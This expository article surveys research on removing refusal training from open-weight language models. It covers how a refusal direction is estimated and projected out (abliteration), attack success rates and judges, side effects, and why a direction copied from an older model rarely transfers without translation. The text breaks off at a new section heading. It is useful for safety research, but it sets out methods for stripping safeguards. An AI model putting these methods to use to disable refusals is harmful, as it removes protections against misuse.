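# Removing refusals from new open-weight models with directions found on older ones

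## Open weights, refusal training and attacks from the inside

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM. The strongest open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the gap at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse requests for help with things like weapons or computer break-ins. Anyone who has the parameters can undo that training. One way is to find the internal signal that goes with a refusal and suppress it. Someone who has done this on one model may hope to skip most of the work on the next.

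### Weights, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does some arithmetic on the vectors and passes the result to the next. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

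The weights, or parameters, are the fixed numbers that this arithmetic uses. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whether a user asks for a soup recipe or a poison. The activations are the vectors that come out of each layer, and they differ with every text. In most current models a layer adds something to the vector it receives and leaves the rest in place. Leaving aside the way tokens influence one another, the step is

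$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l),$$

where $h_l$ is the activation entering layer $l$ and $f_l$ is the function that the layer's weights define. A change to $h_l$ partway up the stack therefore carries through to everything the model computes afterwards, including its choice of words. Someone who chats with a model on a company's website has no access to any of this. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can read every activation and overwrite it.

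### Pretraining and refusal training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The developer has the model predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce its errors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Developers find that knowledge hard to remove later. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not.

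Refusal training comes afterwards and uses far less data. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with polite refusals, or has people rate its answers and adjusts the weights towards the answers they prefer. Nothing in the procedure is specific to harm. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used it to make a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama refuse school arithmetic, and the model then declined 95.5% of the problems. When the researchers got past the refusals with their gentlest method, accuracy returned almost to its old level, so the training had left the knowledge needed to answer largely intact.

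### Hosted and downloaded models

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and sells access can log and filter every request and answer, close an abuser's account, or replace the model overnight. OpenAI replaced a model in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. OpenAI can stop distributing it but has no control over the copies people already have.

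Filters shipped with an open-weight model protect it no better, because whoever runs the model can leave them switched off. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the correction helps only where users install it, and that one person's altered copy can supply many others. The framework, written jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the developer Z.ai, opens with a long account of the benefits of openness: independent audits, research that needs access to a model's internals, private use on local machines, and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect.

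Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, another Z.ai model, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against hosted Claude models with their safeguards on. The testers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Hosted models can be attacked successfully too. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a different Anthropic team, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), ran an automated prompt attack that got past the filters on three Claude models 92% to 100% of the time. A host can respond to such a finding by retraining its filters for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model has no equivalent fix.

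### Three routes past a refusal

Both kinds of model can refuse requests, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), refusals are much easier to remove from open-weight models. This is because the methods of attack differ in the access they require.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | What the attack changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A way to send text to the model | The input only |
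| Internal attacks | The weights and a machine to run them on | Activations while the model runs, or the weights themselves through a calculated edit |
| Further training | The weights, or a host's paid fine-tuning service | The weights, through many small updates on example answers |

A prompt attack, or jailbreak, phrases the request in a way that the refusal training failed to cover, such as a role-play, a cipher or a rare language. It works on both hosted and downloaded models, although some automated searches for such wording need the weights. A fine-tuning attack trains the model further on examples of compliance. It can also be used on a hosted model if the host sells fine-tuning. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which ten examples were enough to break GPT-3.5's refusals.

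In an internal attack, the attacker identifies the part of a model's activations associated with refusing and removes it, without persuasive wording or a training run. Doing this while the model runs leaves the stored weights untouched, and the refusals return when the attacker stops intervening. Writing the same change into the weights, known as abliteration, makes it permanent and gives the attacker a file to share. NPR counted over 6,000 abliterated models on the hosting site Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Che and colleagues group internal attacks and fine-tuning as "model tampering", which is reasonable because both change the model's internal workings rather than its prompt. Fine-tuning produces new weights for one particular model, while an internal attack also produces a refusal direction, meaning a direction in activation space whose presence makes the model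 refuse. This finding is small and portable, which matters for reusing earlier work.

### What removing a refusal leaves unchanged

Suppressing a model's refusals does not add to its knowledge. If the model never learned some piece of chemistry, it will now answer questions about it, but the answers will be poor. Further training is the only method of removing refusals that can also add knowledge, but it requires suitable training material, so the attacker must already have much of the information they want from the model.

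Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, keep willingness and knowledge apart by measuring each separately and multiplying:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{compliance rate} \times \text{accuracy}.$$

Compliance is the share of dangerous open-ended requests that the model goes along with. Accuracy is measured with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless technical topics. The researchers calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters, so even a model that would refuse to answer gets a score. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of the requests. The product of accuracy and compliance is 0.035. Removing the model's refusals might raise compliance to 95% and the product to 0.665 without changing its accuracy. A model with 30% accuracy would reach only 0.285 after the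 same treatment, and even that overstates its ability, because random guessing among four options scores 25%.

The toolkit's name refers to the difference between the product before removal and the product after. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this gap widened with model size in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, because larger models had more knowledge for refusals to withhold. A removal method that did little harm on last year's model may therefore do much more on a larger successor, even if the method is unchanged.

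### Refusal rate and attack success rate

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a judge says the model answered harmfully. For $n$ requests $q_1, \dots, q_n$ and one answer $y_i$ to each,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(q_i, y_i),$$

where the judge $J$ returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for anything else. The judge may be a person, another language model or a mere list of phrases such as "I cannot help". The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a reply can avoid refusing and still be useless.

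Nikolić and colleagues trained a model to refuse arithmetic questions. Asked how many apples a grocer has left after selling five of twelve, it declines, but under attack it may answer "nine". A judge that checks only for refusals would count this as a success, even though the answer is wrong. Arithmetic answers are easier to check than bomb-making instructions, so the researchers could measure the damage. They define the "jailbreak tax" as the fraction of the original accuracy that an attack destroys. If a model solved 90% of problems before refusal training and solves 45% of those it answers under attack, the tax is one half. The worst of their eight attacks, which heavily rewrote the prompt, had a tax of up to 92%, while others had almost none.

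Defenders should not rely on this loss of performance. Zhu and colleagues applied 28 prompt attacks to a range of Claude models and found an average loss of 33.1% in the weakest, Haiku 4.5, but 7.7% in the strongest, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. Internal attacks do not require the model to decode a cipher or stay in a role, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that suppressing the refusal direction degraded ordinary answers less than fine-tuning did.

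The choice of judge can change an attack's measured success rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) showed that earlier evaluation methods had overstated how well jailbreaks worked, and proposed a scoring scheme that many later studies use. A refusal scores zero. Any other reply is rated from 1 to 5 on how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, and its score is $(s + c - 2)/8$, which runs from 0 to 1. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges on the same attacks against three small open-weight models. Translating requests into rare languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when the judge only searched for refusal phrases, but in 4 of 150 when a language model applied the StrongREJECT scheme and scores above 0.5 counted as successes. On one of the models, 31 of the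 50 selected replies were just translations of the request back into English.

Nguyen and colleagues found that neither judge was always stricter. An attack that hides requests in nested fiction scored zero with a trained classifier and 37.3% with the StrongREJECT judge. The researchers had no human labels to determine which score was right.

A success rate means little unless the reader knows who judged the replies and how many tries the attacker had. Many studies count an attack on a request as successful if any one of several replies passes. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each independent try has about a 60% chance of working at least once in ninety tries.

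### The attacker and the question of reuse

The attacker has downloaded a newly released model, the target, and can run it, read its activations and change anything inside it. Tse and colleagues note that this already takes serious computing power and skill for the largest models. The attacker does not have the developer's training data and cannot count on the developer's help, but may have an older model, the donor, in which someone has already found a refusal direction.

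*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) assumes the same full access, but without a donor model. To ensure that the attacked model stays capable, it counts only attacks that lower the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by at most 10%. Within that limit, all 21 open-weight models tested, including five with extra defenses built in, scored above 0.74 for harmfulness on the StrongREJECT scale under at least one of nine attacks. Most of the models were small, and the most damaging attack was usually a form of fine-tuning. Even so, an attacker who has the weights and tries several attacks should expect to succeed without using an older model.

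Transfer therefore matters for how much work on a new model it lets an attacker skip. The fair comparison is between a direction borrowed from an older model and a native direction, which the attacker estimates on the target itself. The borrowed direction might remove as many refusals as the native one, or only some of them, or it might work only after so much fitting to the new model that the attacker could have started afresh. If starting afresh takes an afternoon, even a perfect transfer saves no more than an afternoon.

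## How a model represents refusal

A native direction comes from a comparison of averages. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activation that each request produces at the same point in the network, and average each set. The refusal direction is the difference:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The topic, length and wording of every request affect the activation. If both sets of requests vary enough, most of these effects cancel out in the averages, leaving the differences between the two sets as a whole. In a model with refusal training, these differences include a signal that the model is about to refuse.

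Removing the direction takes two steps. The first is to scale $r$ to length 1, which gives $\hat{r}$. The product $\hat{r} \cdot x$ is then the amount of the direction in an activation $x$, and the second step subtracts exactly that amount:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}.$$

Mathematicians call this a projection. A shadow cast by the sun directly overhead is another example, because it shows an object's outline but not its height.

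### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of several thousand, and a model produced these for two harmful and two harmless requests:

| Request | Activation | Amount of the direction | Activation after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 7) | 8.0 | (−0.80, 0.60) |
| Harmful B | (6, 1) | 4.4 | (3.36, −2.52) |
| Harmless A | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Harmless B | (3, −2) | 0.2 | (2.88, −2.16) |

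The harmful average is (5, 4) and the harmless average is (2, 0), so $r$ = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). Harmful A contains 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8 units of this direction. Subtracting 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4) from Harmful A leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which contains none of the direction.

Suppose a later layer triggers a refusal whenever the amount exceeds 3. The model then refuses both harmful requests and answers both harmless ones, but after removal it answers all four. The harmful and harmless averages are now both (1.28, −0.96), so they no longer distinguish the two kinds of request. Adding $r$ to Harmless A moves it to (4, 6), which contains 7.2 units, so the model refuses a request it used to answer.

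Removal also changed the harmless requests. Harmless A had 2.2 units of the direction and now has none, because projection sets every activation's component along $\hat{r}$ to zero, whatever its usual value. In a real model, this affects only one dimension out of thousands, so nearly all of a harmless request's activation stays the same.

### Removal and addition in thirteen models

A difference between averages does not by itself show that the direction affects refusal. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in many ways, and the direction might track one that has no influence on whether a model refuses. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) therefore changed the activations and observed the effects. They used 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

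To test whether refusal depends on the direction, the researchers removed it and gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. Without the direction, the models refused less often and gave harmful answers instead. The researchers scored each reply using a list of refusal phrases and a model trained to detect harmful content.

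Adding the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests was enough to make them refuse these too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The refusal direction also helped to explain a prompt attack. Qwen's 1.8-billion-parameter model can be made to comply with a harmful request by appending a certain nonsense string. With that string, the activations contained about as little of the refusal direction as they did for harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left the amount high. This was one string on one model, but it suggests that some prompt attacks and internal attacks act on the same signal.

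On a second test set of 159 requests, the success of removing the refusal direction depended heavily on the model family. After removal, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests when they were preceded by the developer's standard safety instructions, and 79.9% when they weren't. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 79.2% and 74.8%. Someone who runs the weights also chooses the instructions, so Llama's higher figure better describes an attacker's results. The lower figure still shows that text in the prompt can restore many refusals after removal.

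Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does when someone removes or adds it. They left open whether it represents refusal, harm or danger, or something without a neat label, and they called their result an existence proof.

### One direction, fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. They then removed the English refusal direction from models of four families and tested each model in all 14 languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every language. Removing a direction estimated from German, Chinese or Thai requests instead brought compliance close to or above 90% in every language in which the models had refused reliably.

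Yoruba was the exception, since the models had hardly learned to refuse in it. The unaltered Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. A direction can strengthen or weaken refusals only where the model already connects harmful requests with refusing.

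Wang and colleagues found that the directions from different languages were roughly parallel, which explains why one could replace another. Harmful and harmless requests were farther apart in some languages than in others. On a standard measure of separation, where 1 means perfectly distinct groups, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. Harmful requests that the model failed to refuse lay between the two groups, so the researchers think attacks that translate a request succeed because the separation is weak. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), which reuses their translations, disputes this explanation in its title, attributing the failures in these languages to the model not acting on harm that it does represent.

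The model processes all fourteen languages with the same weights and represents them in the same coordinates. Separately trained models share neither, so transfer between models has to be tested separately.

### Several directions and one common effect

Other researchers soon found that a single direction was too simple a picture. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, stopped comparing averages and let an optimization procedure search for directions with the right effects. It found whole regions of them. If $b_1, \dots, b_n$ are directions at right angles to one another that all control refusal, then in such a region every mixture

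$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0,$$

controls it as well, apart from the case where every $\lambda_i$ is zero. The shape is a cone with its tip at the origin. The researchers tested 256 random directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tried. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, and this happened sooner in small models than in large ones.

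Removing one direction can weaken another at right angles to it. The subtraction itself leaves the amount of the perpendicular direction unchanged, but later layers combine everything they receive, and Wollschläger and colleagues saw the perpendicular direction weaken there. They then searched for directions that did not affect each other at any layer, and found several. Each worked better than a random direction, though those found later were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing at least four of them together produced more harmful answers than removing the difference of averages. The difference of averages therefore missed parts of that model's refusal mechanism.

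A model's refusal direction also varies with the reason for the refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, of incomplete questions, and of questions that treat the model as a person with a body. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Typical values in Gemma 2 9B were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but far from identical.

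Adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, including harmless ones, and only the style of refusal changed. One direction produced moral disapproval, and another produced a terse statement of confusion. Removing a direction was more selective. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests they had other reasons to refuse. A direction estimated from a mixture of all eleven kinds of refusal overturned between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals in a pool of mixed requests, depending on the model. On Gemma, no single-category direction overturned more than 14.1% of that pool, which is hard to reconcile with the safety direction's removal of most safety refusals. Both results suggest that the refusals a direction removes depend partly on the requests averaged to estimate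 it.

### Deciding to refuse and giving a reason

A model may decline a question because the answer could hurt someone or because it does not know the answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (September 2026), Son, Kim and colleagues investigated whether the same mechanism produces both kinds of refusal. They wrote questions in sets of four. A set might include a request for a fictional person's phone number, which cannot exist, and a request for a real private individual's number, each paired with a nearly identical question that the model should answer. This pairing kept differences in topic and wording from being mistaken for differences between the kinds of refusal.

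The researchers kept the 213 sets on which all six of their models refused and answered as intended. Three of the models were ordinary chat models of seven to nine billion parameters, and three were versions the researchers had retrained on both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the knowledge direction and the safety direction were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. That is higher than most of the values Joad and colleagues reported, perhaps because the questions were closely matched.

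The overlap was lopsided. Son and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell safety refusals from their answerable counterparts, and it was right 80% to 86% of the time on the knowledge questions. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58% to 63% of the time on the safety questions, not far above chance. A safety direction seems to be mostly a general signal to refuse, while a knowledge direction contains more that is specific to not knowing.

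The signals that distinguish the two kinds of refusal stayed close to zero through most of the network and separated only in the final layers. There, the shared direction favored words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words about current availability. The researchers describe this as committing to a refusal first and specifying the grounds later. Their data excludes borderline requests and multi-turn conversations, so the two stages may be less distinct in ordinary use. Adding the directions to harmless requests increased refusals strongly in the retrained Llama model but only a little in the retrained Gemma.

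*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) also found a division by depth, after splitting refusal in Gemma 2 9B into a component for self-referential requests and one for harmful requests. Removing the self-referential component had an effect from the early layers onwards, while removing the harmful-request component did almost nothing until around the middle of the network. Removing the harmful-request component late in the network also changed the wording of refusals, from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. A late intervention can therefore change how a model phrases a refusal that is already determined.

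### Recognizing harm without refusing it

Averaging also confuses harmfulness with refusal, because the harmful requests in the comparison are usually ones the model refuses and the harmless requests are usually ones it answers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful requests that the model mistakenly answered and harmless requests that it mistakenly refused. At the last word of the request, the activations for these mistakes resembled those for other requests that were equally harmful. By the end of the full prompt, after the formatting that follows the user's words, they resembled those for other requests that got the same response, whether an answer or a refusal.

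The researchers then appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed its reply from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though that direction makes a model refuse harmless requests when the question isn't there.

A reader of the researchers' forum post objected that "No" is an answer, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer at all. The researchers accepted the distinction and replied that the direction mainly makes the model produce words of refusal, whatever form these take in context. The test therefore shows that the two directions differ, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction represents a general idea of declining.

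Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm signal remained largely unchanged after further training had taught a model to accept harmful requests. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) similarly reports that in longer conversations, harmful and harmless content stayed easier to tell apart than the states associated with refusing. A model that no longer refuses may therefore still represent a request as harmful. A host can use that signal to block requests, but anyone running a downloaded copy can ignore it.

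### Where to read the direction

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues estimated their directions in this sum, but Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found a cleaner signal in a layer's output before it is added.

Their experiment was a defense. They took a prompt attack that succeeded 98% of the time against two models, Mistral-7B and Falcon-Mamba, the second of which lacks the attention mechanism that most language models use to relate words to one another. Whenever a detector flagged a request as harmful, the researchers added a refusal direction of fixed strength. They varied where they estimated the direction and where they added it, and measured how often the attack still succeeded:

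| Direction estimated in | Direction added to | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | Fresh output | 6% | 15% |
| Fresh output | Running sum | 6% | 23% |
| Running sum | Running sum | 100% | 48% |

The results depended heavily on where the direction was estimated, but where it was added made no statistically clear difference. The 100% compliance rate is not alarming, because it mostly reflects how the judge scored replies. In a related test with a direction from the running sum, fewer than one in ten Falcon-Mamba replies were coherent, and the judge counted the rest, which were repetitive, as compliance.

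Bosco and Srinivasan tested this rule by adding directions, and they note that a direction from the running sum can still work within a narrow range of low strengths. Removal depends less on the rule than their table might suggest, since the directions that stopped refusals in thirteen models and fourteen languages all came from the running sum. The rule matters more when a direction is carried to another model, because anything else the estimate picked up goes with it.

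### Side effects of removal

Arditi and colleagues described removal as surgical, and their tests of knowledge mostly support this. For the largest model of each family, scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. They note that many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, where a model might reasonably hesitate.

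Part of that loss comes from the method of finding the direction, because removing a difference of averages evidently removes something besides refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues compared two methods in seven newer models. TruthfulQA scores fell by 3.0 to 8.3 points when they removed a difference of averages, but by 1.8 to 4.4 points when they removed directions that their search had selected partly for leaving harmless answers unchanged.

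Knowledge tests have right answers, so they are a poor measure of a model's inclinations. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) examined whether abliteration changes a model's judgment on a task with no reliable right answer, predicting whether a share price would rise or fall over the coming week. Two open-weight models, one from the Gemma 4 family and one from Qwen3, and an abliterated version of each read the same analysts' notes and debate transcripts on 60 Warsaw-listed companies in each of 18 weeks. Each model made every prediction five times, for a total of 5,400 predictions per model and 21,600 in all.

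The abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0). For Qwen the increase was 7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła had registered the prediction that abliterated models would be more optimistic before collecting the data. A rising market cannot explain the gap, since both versions of each model were given the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. None of the models had any skill at picking shares.

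After abliteration, stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.008 in Gemma, a tiny but statistically significant change, and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. Both abliterated models used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticize their own decisions. The unaltered models refused none of their 10,800 decisions, so the task contained no refusals to remove.

Projection may explain this, although Fafuła did not test any explanation. If a question about shares normally produces some of the refusal direction, as Harmless A did in the toy example, setting that amount to zero changes what the later layers receive. The direction might overlap with caution in general, and the overlap could differ between models. The study cannot separate this from other causes. Both abliterated models came from one outside author whose exact procedure is not fully public, and the experiment covered a single task in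 Polish with the model playing a research director. A general increase in agreeableness could also explain the added optimism about share prices.

Even so, the results count against the claim that removing refusal leaves the rest of a model's behavior unchanged. Arditi and colleagues had only preliminary evidence for that claim, and Fafuła found a sizeable change in a setting unrelated to refusal. Removal does leave the model's knowledge, which matters most for misuse, largely intact. The change in judgment matters more to people who download an abliterated model to make decisions for them, and they would not learn of it from a good score on a knowledge test.

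## Why a direction cannot simply be copied to another model

An attacker can copy an older model's refusal direction into a newer model if their activations have the same number of dimensions, but this usually has almost no effect. Training starts from random weights, and nothing in training determines which combination of dimensions a model will use for refusal, so two models can refuse the same requests but represent refusal along unrelated directions.

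*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that attacks on the input can transfer between models because all the models take the same kind of input, while attacks on activations transfer only if the models' activations happen to line up. The first part would explain why wording that defeats one language model's refusals often defeats another's, and why doctored photographs that fool one image classifier often fool others. The second would explain a failure that two research groups found in 2024, when they optimized images to break the refusals of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The images, which the paper treats as attacks on activations, failed on every model except the ones they were made for.

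### One function in two sets of coordinates

The argument begins with a donor and a target that compute exactly the same function. The donor turns an input $x$ into an activation $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and takes the dot product with a fixed vector $w$ to get its output:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

The target uses different coordinates. An invertible matrix $Q$ relates its activations to the donor's, and its output vector compensates for the change:

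$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w.$$

In the product $\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x)$, $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$ cancel, so the target's output equals the donor's for every input. If an attacker changes the input from $x$ to $x + \delta$, both outputs change by the same amount, so the attack transfers perfectly whatever $Q$ is.

An attack on activations instead adds $\delta$ to $\phi(x)$, which changes the donor's output by $w \cdot \delta$. Adding the same $\delta$ to the target's activation changes its output by $\tilde w \cdot \delta = w \cdot Q\delta$. The $Q$ does not cancel, because the attacker never converted $\delta$ to the target's coordinates.

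In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, Harmful A had the activation (4, 7), which contained 8 units of the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the target model's activations are the donor's rotated by 90 degrees. The target's activation for the same request is then (−7, 4), which contains 8 units of its own refusal direction, (−0.8, 0.6). Removing the donor's direction from this activation leaves (−6.4, 4.8), which still contains 8 units of the target's direction, so the target still refuses.

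### How much of the effect survives

A 90-degree turn is the worst case in two dimensions. To find the typical loss, Gupta and colleagues take the strongest attack of a given size on the donor, which points along $w$, and divide its effect on the target by its effect on the donor. If $Q$ preserves lengths, as rotations and reflections do, this transfer ratio is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta,$$

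where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. A ratio of 1 means the full effect, 0 means none, and a negative ratio means that the attack pushes the target the wrong way.

Now suppose that $Q$ is a completely random rotation or reflection. Then $Qw$ is equally likely to point anywhere, and $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1 in $H$ dimensions. The squares of all $H$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so $R^2$ averages $1/H$. When $H$ is large, $R$ nearly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{H}$. The average size of such a variable, ignoring its sign, is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation:

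$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{H}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

Many models of seven or eight billion parameters have 4,096 dimensions, so the average $|R|$ is $0.798/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.0125. A direction copied unchanged therefore keeps roughly 1% of its effect on average, and half the time that effect has the wrong sign. Gupta and colleagues show that the chance of $|R|$ reaching $t$ is at most $2e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$, where $H$ is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance of keeping even 10% of the effect, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

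A copied direction loses more of its effect in removal by projection than in addition, because projection uses the direction twice, once to measure an amount and once to subtract it. If an activation lies along the target's own refusal direction, removing a copied direction at an angle $\theta$ to it shrinks the activation's refusal component by a fraction $\cos^2\theta$. On average that is 1/4,096, or about 0.02%.

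### How well real models fit the assumptions

Many pairs of models have activations of different lengths. A list of 4,096 numbers cannot be used in a model whose activations have 5,120, so Gupta and colleagues could compare activations directly only within groups of models of equal width. They ran the same 100 text passages through independently developed models in each group and found that the cosine similarity between the activations averaged below 0.05. Random rotations would give typical values between about 0.01 and 0.02 for models of these widths. This result is consistent with unrelated coordinates, but the measurement is too coarse to show that the rotation is random.

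The donor and target are unlikely to compute the same function, since two separately developed models never give identical probabilities for every next word. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that if two models did give identical probabilities, an invertible linear map would connect the activations from which they compute their outputs, under a mild condition on how varied those activations are. Nearly identical probabilities do not guarantee such a map. The paper constructs pairs of models whose outputs are as similar as one likes, but whose activations are not related by any linear map. It also reports substantial differences between real image classifiers that performed similarly well. In simulations, wider networks were more alike, which is some reassurance for large language models.

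Gupta and colleagues assume that models differ by a random rotation, but acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than that. A copied direction may work better than the formula predicts if the two models' coordinates are not random relative to each other, but if no linear map relates their activations, even a carefully translated direction may fail.

### Tests on classifiers, language models and images

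Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same design and data but different random starting weights. They searched for a single disturbance that would make the classifiers mistake images of one class for another. When they added the disturbance to the images, it worked about as well on classifiers left out of the search as on those included. When they added it to the activations, its success on the left-out classifiers dropped sharply. Making the disturbance stronger did not help, nor did optimizing it against up to seven classifiers at once. Attacks on the first layer did sometimes transfer, possibly because the networks had not yet diverged much there.

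For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are optimized vectors placed ahead of the request in the position normally taken by word vectors. A soft prompt need not correspond to any text. The researchers optimized soft prompts to break the refusals of eight models, divided into three groups whose members had the same width, then tried each prompt on the other models in its group, where the prompts overwhelmingly failed. The prompts also varied greatly in strength from one random start to the next, even on the model they were made for, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. A soft prompt can also depend on any quirk of its model, whereas a refusal direction is an average over many requests, so the failure of soft prompts to transfer does not prove that refusal directions will also fail to transfer.

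The same attack worked between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model further on three different datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 versions including the original. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these, often with no loss of strength. The average cosine similarity between any two versions' activations was above 0.9. Copying a direction without translation may therefore work when a new release is a lightly retrained version of an older model. None of the 13 versions had more than 800 steps of extra training, so the experiment does not show how much retraining it takes for the activations to stop matching.

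In the vision-language models that Gupta and colleagues studied, one network turns an image into vectors, and an adapter converts these into vectors that a language model can process alongside text. Each model has its own adapter. An image therefore reaches the language model as a change to its activations, while text reaches every model in the same form. In their last experiments, the researchers optimized strings of text against pairs of these models and tested them on 14 others. The success rate on the new models ranged from 0% to 100%, and tended to be higher when they were built on the same family of language model as the pair. In earlier experiments, images had shown almost no transfer.

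Measurements suggested that the adapters were preventing attacks from transferring between models. Immediately after the adapter, no two models represented the same pictures similarly, but by the final layer, models built on the same language model did. When the researchers left out the vision network and the adapter and optimized the vectors that the language model receives, the attacks transferred to other models.

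### Translating a direction with an alignment map

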